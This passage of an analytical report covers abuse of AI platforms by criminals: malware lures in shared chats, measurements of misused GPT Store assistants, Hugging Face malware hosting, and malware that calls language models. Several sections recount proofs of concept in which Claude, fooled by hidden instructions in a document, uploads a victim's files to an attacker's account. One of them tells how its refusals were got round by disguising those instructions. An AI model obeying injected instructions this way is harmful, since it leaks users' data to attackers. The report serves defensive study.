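| ChatGPT, Grok and Claude chats | Shared link | Wrote or repeated the instructions | Visits to the chat, in Claude's case with Google's ad labels attached |
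| "Apple Support" | Account display name | None | The name of a famous company on an ordinary account |
| Outage notices | Shared page made from code | Unclear | A link from a copy of OpenAI's notice to an outside site |
| Fake Claude download page | Published artifact | Unclear | More than 7,000 views, and a link to an outside download |
| "Plus 5.6" | Assistant configuration | Gave the notice in reply to every prompt | An official-sounding name, and the same reply to everyone |

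The model was most active in "Plus 5.6", where each visitor had a live but repetitive conversation with it. Even there, its only role was to show visitors a notice. An ordinary web page with the same notice would have worked about as well if the attackers could have put it at the same address.

Moonlock's test provides the best evidence on the model's role in the shared chats. The testers gave Claude the text of the real lure and had it reproduce the instructions. Claude did so but added a scam warning about pasting commands. When the testers shared the chat, the platform published the link anyway. The criminals' chats had no such warning, and Moonlock thinks the criminals got the model to store the prepared text and repeat it on request.

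This is one informal test by a company that sells security software. Claude had warned of a scam in the conversation, but nothing connected that warning to the Share button, so the chat could still be published under Anthropic's domain. If the test is representative, a provider could catch some of these chats by making better use of what its model already detects.

There is less evidence about the December conversations. Semon suggested to IT Brew that the attackers might have had the platform display content prepared elsewhere, so that the instructions only appeared to come from the chatbot. Gridinsoft's *AI Chats Are Delivering AMOS Stealer Through Google Search Results* reports that the Grok conversation had a banner about custom instructions, which suggests that its creator had told Grok how to respond. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware*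 reports that testers found both chatbots replicating the attack. Huntress's own account shows only that its researchers reproduced the search results and found a matching chat on Grok, not that either model would give an ordinary user the malicious command.

### Why a classifier may pass each item

Installation advice is among the most common requests to chatbots, and legitimate answers often include a command to paste, since many programming tools are installed that way. Maharaj argues that AI tools have made pasting commands normal for people who lack the experience to tell a safe command from a harmful one. A classifier that blocked every answer containing such a command would make the chatbot much less useful to programmers.

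A malicious command usually differs from a harmless one in the address it contacts, and the attackers had encoded the addresses so that readers wouldn't recognise them. Because the encoding is itself a clue, I would expect a classifier built to detect such commands to catch a fair number of the shared chats. But OpenAI's moderation model for shared ChatGPT conversations is designed to detect other things.

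The later lures contained even less for a classifier to detect. The outage notices, the Claude artifact and "Plus 5.6" included no command, because the attackers had moved the harmful step to an outside page. A short notice about high traffic with a link under it is bland text. The provider could follow the link, but the fake ChatGPT download page showed scanners harmless content.

Much of the harm comes from how the text is published and promoted. The Claude instructions would have hurt nobody if they had stayed in the attacker's private chat, and a security trainer might ask for nearly the same words. They became dangerous when the attacker published them under Apple's name and paid Google to show them to people who were trying to install Claude. A classifier run on the conversation has no information about the publication or the ad, and it has the name only if the provider includes the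 display name in its input.

The providers could have seen some evidence of the advertising. When someone clicks on a Google ad, the address that the browser requests can include a code for the ad campaign. Trend Micro and Zscaler both used these codes to count campaigns. Anthropic's servers would have received the same codes, because the visitors were requesting Anthropic's pages. Very few people who share chats pay to advertise them. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain a command and receive traffic from paid ads.

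### What the companies did, and how long the lures lasted

Anthropic's response to Trend Micro is the fullest on record. It investigated, banned the accounts responsible and disabled the malicious chats. It was also working on further protections for the sharing feature, but Trend Micro doesn't describe them, and Anthropic's users can't easily tell whether they have worked. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used* covered another malicious shared Claude chat that Huntress had analysed, but the chat may predate those protections.

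For artifacts, Anthropic relied mainly on a disclaimer. Every artifact page has the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified", and Huntress writes that Anthropic doesn't vet the content beyond this. TechRadar reports that the company had added the notice in response to earlier abuse. In December, Semon had suggested a similar warning for shared chats, telling users not to run commands or download anything. The July artifact suggests that such a warning would not work well. Some of its visitors may well have read the notice and left, but people in at least 29 organisations did not.

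OpenAI removed the "Plus 5.6" GPT by September 25, after Huntress reported it. The attackers soon made another one and advertised that too. When Zorz checked on September 29, the replacement was still online but no longer pointed to the malicious page. OpenAI hadn't answered IT Brew's questions about the December conversations. xAI promptly replied to the same questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

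Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the advertising accounts behind the December campaign. This was probably the quickest way to stop the ads from reaching more victims. But in November 2026 the security company Cato Networks described malicious Google ads for Claude Code and Codex that led to fake installer pages and ran under the names of unrelated businesses, one of them apparently in nutrition. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reports that Cato suspects the attackers had hijacked those businesses' accounts. If so, each suspension penalizes a legitimate advertiser, and the attackers move to another stolen account.

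Huntress says that such lures often stay up for only hours or days. The dated cases mostly fit this pattern, though some lures stayed up too long. Huntress began investigating the December ChatGPT link on December 5 and published its findings on December 9. According to Engadget, the link remained in Google's results for at least another half a day. The Claude chats used to install a password stealer were still available five days after their public disclosure on May 10.

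Taking a page down also doesn't help computers that are already infected, and it may not stop new infections. Anthropic had removed the artifact by July 22, but Huntress kept seeing incidents through August that involved the outside site the artifact had linked to. The malware was also built to survive takedowns. Securonix explains that it looked up its operator's instructions in a record on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can edit or delete.

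### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from companies that sell protection against them. Several of their reports end with a pitch for the product that detected the attack, and all the companies have reasons to make the threat sound new and large. The technical findings still have some support, because different companies found the same kinds of pages independently, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acted on the reports. The reports' wording deserves more suspicion, most clearly where they call page visits "victims".

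Each company also sees mostly its own customers. Huntress's count of 29 organisations is therefore a minimum, and TechRadar notes that others may have fallen for the same artifact. Trend Micro found that about two-thirds of visits came from the Asia-Pacific region and 30.5 per cent from Taiwan alone, which it interprets as deliberate targeting. That may be right, but Trend Micro has its headquarters in Tokyo, and if its customers are concentrated in the region, its data would overrepresent visits from there.

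Trend Micro's report also has small inconsistencies. It describes the activity as lasting seven weeks, although the dates it gives span almost ten, and it puts the Asia-Pacific share at both 67.2 and 67.4 per cent. Neither matters much, but they are a reason not to rely on the report's figures to three digits.

Adding the reports' counts together would introduce further error. Trend Micro, Zscaler, Moonlock and Push Security all described Claude chats with "Apple Support" branding between May and June, and some of them were surely looking at the same pages. The units also differ, since Trend Micro counted visits, Zscaler counted ad campaigns, and Huntress counted affected organisations or incidents.

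The AI companies could settle much of this, because they know how many malicious pages they have removed, how long each was online and how many people opened it. These accounts include such a figure only for the July artifact, which had 7,000 views, and not for the shared chats or "Plus 5.6".

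## Large-scale measurements of custom assistants, model repositories and cloud abuse

Security companies discovered the campaigns described above through individual victims or ads, so their reports can't show how common such abuse is. Several research teams have tried to measure it across whole services, mostly in the stores where AI companies list custom assistants. Their estimates of the share of assistants that break the rules range from about 0.3 per cent to 50 per cent. Much of that variation arises because the teams counted different things as abuse. Very little of what they counted resembles SesameOp or the fake download pages.

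### Misused assistants in the GPT Store

The most careful count comes from *GPTRACKER*, a paper by Shen, Shen and colleagues for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The front page of the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory of custom assistants, shows only about 200 of them, so the team searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. They repeated this every two weeks from March to October 2024 and found 755,297 assistants in total. OpenAI had announced that users made more than three million in the first two months, so the crawl reached at most about a quarter of them. Many of the rest were presumably private.

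The researchers judged each assistant by its name, description and conversation starters, which are clickable sample questions. They couldn't use the instructions, because OpenAI leaves that field blank for everyone except the builder. They gave the public text to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, along with eleven kinds of forbidden use taken from the company's policies, and asked for risk scores between 0 and 1. The model scored 3,166 assistants above the cut-off of 0.7. Two of the researchers then read all of these and kept the 2,051 that both considered misused, about one in 370 of all the assistants studied.

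These builders more or less advertised what they were doing. The largest group, with 710 assistants, offered help with illegal activity. Another 544 fell under fraud. Many of these were offered as tools for rewriting AI-generated text to evade detectors, and one builder published 97 such assistants in four hours. Only 148 concerned malware. In most of these cases the model does the objectionable work, though it sometimes refuses. When the team tried the builders' own sample questions, assistants in the hate speech group answered fewer than half, while those in the malware group answered more than four-fifths.

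The figure of 2,051 is probably too low. The researchers dropped every case on which they disagreed, such as an assistant called "Poison Maker" whose sample questions were harmless. They also checked for misses by reading 120 randomly chosen assistants that the model had passed, and found no misuse. But a sample that small can't rule out a misuse rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, which in a store of this size would mean almost 19,000 missed assistants.

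Because criminals hide the purpose of malware lures, Shen and colleagues separately checked the web domains that appeared with the assistants. Using VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 90 security companies, they found 50 domains that at least four companies considered malicious. These domains appeared on 446 assistants. One builder had made 21 assistants about subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing, with arrows in the descriptions pointing to a harmless-looking domain that redirected visitors to a phishing site. Another had listed a suspected malware site next to the builder's name on 80 assistants.

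This measurement is the closest to the lures of 2026, because the attacker uses the assistant's public page to direct visitors to another site and the model doesn't need to generate any text. OpenAI could have seen that the same domain appeared in 80 assistants, and it could have followed the redirect.

However, the 446 may be too high because domain reputation is an unreliable guide. Google's list of unsafe sites included only three of the malicious domains. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) tried a similar check with a looser standard in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*. They found 677 suspect domains, whose owners had published 4,264 assistants, and detected malicious intent in only 106 of those assistants.

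A smaller study by Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, tested 1,000 assistants and found no malicious redirects. This is consistent with the larger count of 446 in 755,297, because at that rate a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average.

### How many OpenAI removed

On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused assistants to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73 per cent) were gone, the largest removal of misused assistants in the team's data. Many had already been online for months, which suggests that OpenAI's own review had missed or approved them.

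The removals give the team's labels some support, though OpenAI might have accepted the list without checking every entry. Five builders made replacements after losing an assistant. One brought back "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" three days later as "Vortex GPT".

There is less evidence on what OpenAI removes without outside help. Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 assistants disappear from six stores over five months and judged that 132 had probably broken a policy. Outsiders can see that a page is gone but usually not why, and builders often delete or hide their own assistants.

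### What the hidden instructions contain

Hou and colleagues also tried to study the assistants' instructions as well as their public descriptions. They collected 786,036 assistants from the GPT Store and five other stores, and obtained the instructions for 57,317 of them, or 7 per cent. Some stores let builders publish their instructions. For the GPT Store, the team had to reverse-engineer them, which was slow, and obtained instructions for 22,961 assistants.

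The researchers had both a description and instructions for 42,892 assistants, and a language model rated 35 per cent of the pairs as inconsistent. Mismatched details and missing information were common reasons, so many of these builders may just have written poor descriptions, but a few were hiding something. On a store called FlowGPT, one assistant's description called it "the most secure AI source", while its instructions held complete code for malware, which a check limited to descriptions would have missed.

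The paper reports that 15,996 assistants, 28 per cent of those with readable instructions, had "malicious intent", but this label is much too strong. An assistant received it if a language model gave it a high enough toxicity score and it matched at least two words from a list of 31,783. The words that matched most often included "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power", so an assistant playing a character from a romance or an adventure story could be labelled malicious. FlowGPT accounted for 13,562 of the cases, while the rate in the GPT Store was 3.2 per cent.

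Uploaded files were harder still to examine. The team counted 192,714 files attached to assistants in the GPT Store but could download only 559, all of them data tables in a single format. They reported malicious content in 198 of these, or 35 per cent. They used both the word list and VirusTotal but gave one combined figure, so a table of swear words may have counted the same as a file containing malware. The 35 per cent rate also can't be generalised to the other 99.7 per cent of files, because the sample included only files that happened to be downloadable.

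### Copied and look-alike assistants

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, looked for impersonation in nearly the same collection of assistants. They varied the names of the 1,000 most popular ones, for instance by adding "pro" or removing punctuation, and searched for matches. They also compared descriptions and instructions to find copies. They reported 3,509 look-alikes and 9,575 clones across the six stores.

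Many of the look-alikes probably weren't meant to impersonate anyone, since the GPT Store allows duplicate names and builders can choose the same generic name independently. The most duplicated name was "Prompt Engineer", with 214 copies, followed by "Translator". The researchers filtered out some common names and acknowledged that false positives remained.

They inspected a sample by hand to see how many were harmful. Of 347 look-alikes, 65 broke the stores' rules, as did 18 of 370 clones. The paper's abstract describes this as malicious behaviour "including phishing, malware distribution, fake content dissemination, and aggressive ad injection", but the detailed results are much milder. Most of the offending look-alikes steered users towards sexual, violent or illegal content. One assistant, about 0.3 per cent of the sample, linked to an unknown website that might have been used for phishing,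 and the breakdown lists no malware.

This kind of name-matching would also have had trouble with "Plus 5.6", because the researchers compared names only with those of popular assistants, not those of OpenAI's own products.

### Why the rates disagree

In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) report the highest and most recent estimate. They collected 6,233 medical assistants from the GPT Store in January 2026 and examined 1,500. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each one's public text against four kinds of misuse, and 49.8 per cent scored above the threshold. One of the four was health consultations, so a high rate is to be expected among medical assistants. Shen and colleagues had left that category out because OpenAI's rules on it were unclear.

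Human reviewers agreed with Gemini about nine times in ten, but they applied the same definition, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is sensible. The sample also over-represents popular assistants, which had the highest rate. Adjusting for that would lower the overall figure to between 37 and 49 per cent, if the less popular assistants in the sample are typical of those outside it.

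| Study | Assistants examined | What counted as abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 in the GPT Store | Forbidden use evident from the public text, confirmed by two people | 0.27% |
| Hou and colleagues | 57,317 in six stores, with readable instructions | A high toxicity score and at least two listed words | 27.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | 347 look-alikes | A breach of store rules found by hand | 18.7% |
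| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical assistants | A high risk score, with health consultations included | 49.8% |

The first row is the most useful for this topic because its definition is narrow and people checked every case, but it mainly measures builders who wanted the model to do something forbidden.

Other studies measure how easily an outsider can make an assistant misbehave. *Unsafe by Design* (2025) reports that more than 95 per cent of custom GPTs lack adequate protections, and *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes sending attack prompts to assistants from a sample of 10,000. Neither study measures how much abuse occurs, since a vulnerable assistant may never have harmed anybody.

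### Android malware in a dataset repository

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models and datasets for others to download, so criminals can use it as a file host. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a campaign that did so in late 2025 without using any AI models.

Victims installed a fake security app called TrustBastion, probably after seeing an ad that claimed their phone was infected. The app contained nothing obviously dangerous. It prompted the user to install an update, contacted the attackers' server, and received a link to a dataset repository on Hugging Face. The "update" stored there was the real malware, which could monitor the screen and show fake login pages for payment services such as Alipay. According to *Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT* (Stahie, 2026), the attackers chose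 Hugging Face because its domain is trusted.

The attackers produced a new version of the malware about every 15 minutes so that lists of known malicious files would always be out of date. When Bitdefender examined the repository, it was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 recorded changes, or about one every seven minutes. Each new version may therefore have involved two changes.

Hugging Face says it scans all uploads with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, but the scanning didn't keep this repository offline. Bitdefender, which sells a rival antivirus product, concluded that the platform had no meaningful filter on what people could upload.

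Scanning for unsafe model files would not have helped much either, because it protects people who load a file as a model. Some model formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file, so scanners look for commands that a model does not need. The TrustBastion update was an ordinary Android app in a folder labelled as a dataset, and nobody was going to load it as a model.

A platform has to look at how people use a repository to notice that it is hosting malware. In this case, Hugging Face could have seen an Android app where data should be, about 200 changes a day, and phones downloading the file directly. Each of these has innocent explanations, but together they would be strange for a dataset. A repository with one malicious model, however, might have normal traffic, so a count of unsafe model files would overlap very little with a count of repositories that host malware.

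The first repository stayed online for more than a month and disappeared at the end of December 2025. Another soon appeared with a differently named app built on the same code. Hugging Face quickly removed the datasets after Bitdefender contacted it. The report covers a single campaign and doesn't give the number of infected phones, so it can't show how common such repositories are.

### A baseline from ordinary web services

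In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues (2023) built Marsea, a tool that analyses malware and identifies samples that use web applications in place of the attacker's own servers. They found 893 such samples out of 10,000, or about 9 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate of how often malware uses ordinary web services. These samples abused 29 different web applications, according to Georgia Tech (2023), where most of the team worked.

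The researchers reported their findings to the companies concerned. According to the paper, they got half of the malicious content taken down. Georgia Tech's announcement that September gives the figure as 79.8 per cent, presumably because removals had continued.

The security company Recorded Future reported a higher estimate. It found that at least a quarter of more than 400 malware families had abused legitimate web services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*. The two results are compatible because the units differ. A family is a group of related programs and counts once, however many samples it has. In Recorded Future's data, attackers abused cloud storage most, followed by messaging apps, particularly Telegram.

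Yao and colleagues presented their work in August 2023, three months before OpenAI introduced custom assistants, and neither estimate measures how often malware stores its messages with an AI company. The baseline does make SesameOp look less unusual, as a new instance of something that about 9 per cent of malware samples were already doing. That figure can't be applied to AI platforms, because their share could be tiny.

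Repeating the study with AI platforms included would be one of the easier ways to find out. An analyst who runs malware in a laboratory can see which functions it calls, and so can distinguish a program that saves a note in a thread from one that asks a model a question. This would cover only malware that somebody has already caught, but it wouldn't require access to any customer's account.

### What outsiders cannot sample

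All the assistant studies began with a store's public listings. Private threads, files, vector stores and account settings don't appear in any listing, so outside researchers can't sample them. None of these crawls would have found SesameOp's account.

Some published material is nearly as hard to reach, because researchers need the address to open a shared link or an unlisted assistant, and companies can restrict an assistant to their own workspace. Hou and colleagues nevertheless found 287 assistants with supposed malicious intent in 227 workspaces, using the same loose definition as before. They also built a harmless-looking task manager with a list of phishing addresses in its files, and OpenAI's platform accepted both public and workspace versions.

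Providers don't face this obstacle, and Pinterest has measured abuse on its own site daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains how the company samples from its records of what users saw, has a language model label the sample, and estimates the share of views that involved prohibited content, with a margin of error.

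An AI company could do much the same for shared links and published pages, where every visit leaves a record. Private storage is harder to measure because people don't view stored threads the way they view Pinterest pages. The company would have to sample accounts or stored objects instead, and some of the content would be encrypted, as SesameOp's messages were. Sampling could also miss rare abuse. If one account in a million were abusing storage, a random sample of 100,000 accounts would contain no cases about nine times out of ten.

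## Researchers' demonstrations, and malware that does use the model

Researchers can't see into other customers' private storage, but they can open their own accounts and test what a platform lets them do. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers published three working tests of this kind, called proofs of concept, that used ordinary features of AI platforms for harmful purposes.

A proof of concept shows that a feature could be misused in a certain way when it was tested, not that any criminal misuses it that way. It is also weaker evidence than people often assume about whether the provider would notice. A researcher usually makes a few requests and stops, while a criminal with a thousand infected computers might make them all day for months, so monitoring that missed the researcher could still catch the criminal.

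### Chatbots as relays

Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 17, 2026) describes how the security company built test malware that exchanged messages with its operator through Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. The malware opened the chatbot's public website in a hidden browser and asked for a summary of a page that the researchers controlled. The summary contained a command for the malware, and the request for the page carried details about the infected computer to the researchers. Anyone watching the victim's network would have seen a computer visiting a popular chatbot.

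This attack used the chatbots' web-browsing feature, and it needed inference because the chatbot had to read the page and write an answer. Microsoft and xAI could in principle have inspected the whole exchange, although an attacker could encode the data to get it past their safeguards. The companies had no attacker account to close, because both chatbots answered visitors who had never logged in. Check Point considers the lack of an account the main advantage for attackers over older channels such as webmail and cloud storage.

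Check Point had not seen any attackers using the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's article describes a proof of concept, though its headline, *AI Assistants Used as Covert Command-and-Control Relays*, gives the impression that attackers were already using it.

### A victim's files in the attacker's account

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found a way to use Anthropic's file storage to steal a Claude user's data. Claude had recently become able to contact other computers while running code. By default it could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly sites where programmers download software. But Anthropic's API was on the list, and it accepts files from anyone with a valid key.

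Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a demonstration in which the victim asked Claude to summarise a document containing instructions Rehberger had hidden there, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Claude followed the instructions, copied the victim's latest conversation into a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's Anthropic account. An attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time this way. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that the attack depended on Claude having network access, which was on by default in certain plans.

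This attack used a model only on the victim's side, where the attacker had to trick Claude into uploading the file. The attacker's account only received the file, much as SesameOp's account only stored messages.

Claude's training made the attack less reliable but did not prevent it. The attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused the hidden instructions for a long while, apparently because the attacker's access key looked suspicious. The refusals continued until Rehberger found a way to disguise the instructions.

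Anthropic was in an unusually good position to detect this attack because it ran both the environment in which Claude was working for one customer and the storage that received a file under another customer's key. The file's contents would have looked innocent, since they were just someone's chat. The mismatch between the two accounts would have been much more informative, and Anthropic could have checked for it without reading the file. Rehberger proposed preventing such mismatches by allowing Claude's working environment to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

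### A login button on Microsoft's domain

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, called agents. A builder can publish an agent on a demonstration page under Microsoft's own domain and include a "Login" button. In *CoPhish* (Datadog Security Labs, October 20, 2025), Katie Knowles showed that the builder can make this button lead anywhere.

In the demonstration it led to a request for permission. Many online services let a user give an outside app access to an account without sharing a password. When the user clicks "Accept", the app receives a token that grants access until it expires or somebody cancels it. Knowles's app asked for access to the user's email and notes. Once the user agreed, the agent forwarded the token to an address that stood in for the attacker's. Microsoft's servers did the forwarding, so the victim's web traffic would have shown no connection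 to that address.

The harm came from the agent's sign-in settings, an automated step attached to them, and the reassuring web address, none of which required running the model. A classifier reading the conversation would have found a greeting and a login code. Microsoft could have seen that the settings pointed to an unfamiliar app and that the sign-in process sent tokens to an outside site, which few honest builders would have reason to set up.

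The attack had limits. Microsoft had already stopped ordinary users from granting apps access to their stored files by default, and it planned to extend the restriction to email, chats and calendars in late October, which would leave mainly their OneNote notebooks exposed. An attacker also needed a foothold inside an organisation to target its ordinary users with the kind of app Knowles describes. The attack was more dangerous when aimed at certain administrators, who could still approve any request from an outside app.

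Datadog recommends that organisations watch Microsoft's audit logs for agents created by unexpected people and for changes to an agent's sign-in process. This is good advice if the attacker builds the agent inside the victim's organisation. But the attacker can also build it in a separate Microsoft account, and those entries would presumably appear in logs that the victim never sees. The victim could still find a record of the permission being granted, but only Microsoft could spot the agent before somebody clicked.

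Datadog described a phishing method and tested it on an account named "Test User", but SC Media's headline, *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign*, presented the demonstration as a campaign.

### How the companies classified the findings

When someone reports a problem like these, its category usually decides which team reads the report. A security team fixes software that does something its designers didn't intend. Model-safety staff work on what the model says or agrees to do. An abuse team closes the accounts of customers who break the rules.

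Rehberger reported the Claude problem on October 25, 2025, through HackerOne, a service that handles bug reports for many companies. The ticket was closed an hour later, with a reply that the issue was explicitly out of scope and a matter of model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that protecting users from adversaries is the role of security, while safety protects them from accidents.

Rehberger's argument is stronger than the first reply, though the reply has some merit. Claude did fail by obeying instructions it should have ignored, and a security team that accepted every report of a model behaving badly would have little time for anything else. But a rule restricting uploads to the user's own account would have stopped this attack even with Claude completely fooled, whereas training a model well only reduces the number of successful attacks. When a fix belongs in the network settings,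 the people in charge of those settings need to get the report.

On October 30 Anthropic confirmed that such data theft was in scope and that the ticket should not have been closed, and blamed a process error. Whoever handled the ticket had apparently misapplied the existing rules.

One mishandled ticket can't show how often reports of this kind end up without an owner, but it is easy to see how they could. The storage accepted a valid key, as designed, so the security team may see no bug. The model-safety team, if it hears about the report, can improve Claude's resistance but can't change who may upload files where. The abuse team has nobody to ban except the researcher. Each team could reasonably think the matter belonged to another, and if the reporting form leads only to the security team, the others have no chance to pick it up. Abuse that involves no model may be even harder to place.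 For example, it isn't obvious where a researcher should have reported that a Claude user could choose the display name "Apple Support".

Check Point described the chatbot relay as service abuse, not a traditional vulnerability, but Microsoft confirmed the finding and changed how Copilot fetches web pages, without specifying the changes. Intelligibberish, a small news site, quotes Microsoft in *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026) as saying that attackers may try to communicate through many services, "including AI-based services". According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*, Microsoft called the Copilot Studio attack social engineering, meaning that it works by deceiving a person, but still said it would address the problem.

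Whether a finding was classed as a security flaw did not reliably predict whether it would be fixed. Microsoft acted or promised to act on two findings that nobody had called a software flaw. Anthropic accepted Rehberger's finding as a proper security report, but the same route was still open eleven weeks later.

A later demonstration targeted Cowork, a newly released Anthropic tool that works on files in folders the user chooses. The security company PromptArmor gave it a folder of confidential property documents, along with a file containing hidden instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Anthropic's API was again on the list of permitted addresses, so the agent could upload the documents to an attacker's account. It did so without asking the user for further approval, according to Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork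 AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the environment in which Cowork runs.

PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to tidy their desktops. Anthropic's earlier documentation also relied on users to protect their own data. It advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, which is a lot to expect of someone who has only requested a summary.

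### Malware that asks a model for help

In the three demonstrations, researchers played the attacker. Other people have written malware that sends prompts to commercial models, and security companies have begun to collect it. How much this malware has been used varies a good deal.

| Malware | What the model was for | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (July 2025) | Supplying commands | Ukraine's cyber emergency team linked it to a phishing campaign |
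| CLOSEDQUORUM (September 2026) | Choosing the next action | Code only |
| x47.c (September 2026) | Choosing how to stay on a computer and hide | A seller's advertisement, documents, screenshots and messages |
| NIK C2 (October 2026) | Analysing stolen data | Samples in circulation and an active server |

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, found CLOSEDQUORUM with a new tool for tracking malware that uses AI. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the program is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency without a human operator. At each step, it can have up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, vote on what to do next, and then carry out the action with the most votes.

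Talos worked this out by reading the code. The publicly circulating copy has placeholders instead of access keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system run. Development versions show how a builder would insert real keys, and other traces connect the developer to posts about stolen payment cards on criminal forums. This evidence makes the system look more like a product in preparation than a classroom exercise, but Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed it.

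The x47.c botnet, a network of infected Windows computers under one operator's control, is known almost entirely from its sales material. Mascellino (2026), in *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*, reports on research by the security company Qrator, which studied what the seller had written and shown to customers. The price in August ranged from $200 to $950, and only the top package included the module that consults Grok. Malware sellers tend to exaggerate, and Qrator found no test results to support the advertised ways of getting past defences. The seller's status messages describe the Grok module in operation, but they aren't independent evidence that it works.

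There is better evidence for NIK C2. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026), also from Cisco Talos, describes at least three versions of the malware and a server that was running during the research. Talos concluded with moderate confidence that it was a working system and more than a proof of concept. The running server shows that somebody had set the system up, but not how many people they stole from with it.

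A human operator runs NIK C2 and uses OpenAI's model as an assistant. The malware records keystrokes and collects passwords, and the operator can have the model analyse the stolen data during the break-in. The infected computer sends the prompt to OpenAI and passes the answer back.

This group of programs is small. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), Fetterman reviewed the field about a year after LAMEHUG and found roughly nine named families, some of them research projects, though he had expected a boom. The new tracking tool has since found about 20 more examples.

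### What the provider could read

All of these programs send prompts that the model must be able to interpret, so the provider can, at least in principle, read them too. SesameOp's operator could encrypt everything because no model had to interpret it.

The text would be more useful for some programs than for others. CLOSEDQUORUM narrows each decision to a short list of options, so its prompts are probably similar across infected machines, and a provider that identified one prompt could search for others like it. But each of the four companies would see only its own part of the voting, and if one blocked the attacker's key, the malware could carry on with the other three.

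NIK C2's operator can type anything, so there may be no standard wording to search for. A request to pick out the important parts of some notes looks the same whether the notes are the customer's own or stolen. A prompt full of another person's passwords would be stronger evidence of abuse.

The account may also belong to the victim. If the operator of NIK C2 supplies no access key, the malware looks for one on the infected computer and uses that. Mascellino reports that OpenAI would then bill the victim, and that its access logs would contain the victim's key and nothing attributable to the attacker. Blocking the account would stop both the malware and the victim's legitimate work. Warning the victim might do more good, since they most need to know about the infection.

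Refusals by the model would affect some of this malware more than others. CLOSEDQUORUM has no built-in way for a person to give it orders, so it would presumably be unable to act if every model refused to vote. NIK C2 would lose the model's analysis but could still steal passwords. The makers of x47.c seem to have planned for this, because the seller's status messages describe local substitutes for when calls to Grok fail.

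x47.c also has an "AI API drain" command, which uses someone else's valid key to make repeated paid requests until the credit runs out, or keeps going if the account tops up automatically. The seller suggested using it against competitors. The victim's website can stay online while its AI features stop working, and filtering the website's traffic doesn't help because the requests go straight to the AI company. An input–output classifier could check every request, since each involves inference, but the prompts can be harmless because their content hardly matters to the attack. The provider would have to notice the sudden change in the account's usage.

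## What usage policies, monitoring documents and reporting laws cover

The criminals and spies described so far all seem to have broken the rules of the platforms they used. Those rules ban malware and fraud in terms broad enough to cover a stored thread or a display name. The companies' published descriptions of their monitoring cover much less, mainly prompts and answers, and new laws on reporting AI incidents cover even less than that.

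### What the policies forbid

Four documents set most of the rules: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20; Anthropic's *Usage Policy*; Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024); and Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, last revised in April 2025.

| Company | Scope | On malware | On fraud and impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of "OpenAI services" | "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" |
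| Anthropic | Anyone who "submits inputs" to its products or services | "Create or distribute malware" | Scams, phishing, and impersonating "real individuals or entities" |
| Google | "your interactions with generative AI" | Content that facilitates "Spam, phishing, or malware" | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" |
| Microsoft | Features of its AI services, and their output | "managing command and control servers" | Claiming to be from a person or company without permission |

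OpenAI's wording covers SesameOp even though the attack involved no model, because running a backdoor through a stored thread is malicious cyber activity on OpenAI's services. The ban on impersonation likewise covers a fake outage notice, no matter who wrote it. OpenAI adopted a single set of policies for all its products in October 2025, three months after Microsoft's team found SesameOp, so the wording may have been different during the attack.

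Microsoft's code already prohibited content that supports malware campaigns before the company's own investigators found SesameOp, and it listed managing command and control servers as an example. SesameOp's operator used another company's storage instead of a server, but that is a very weak argument that the rule doesn't apply.

Anthropic has the longest list, and parts of it closely match the lures of 2026. Its ban on phishing includes "websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages", which describes the fake Claude download page. The "Apple Support" label falls under its ban on impersonating entities to mislead people about where content comes from. Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning under a new account.

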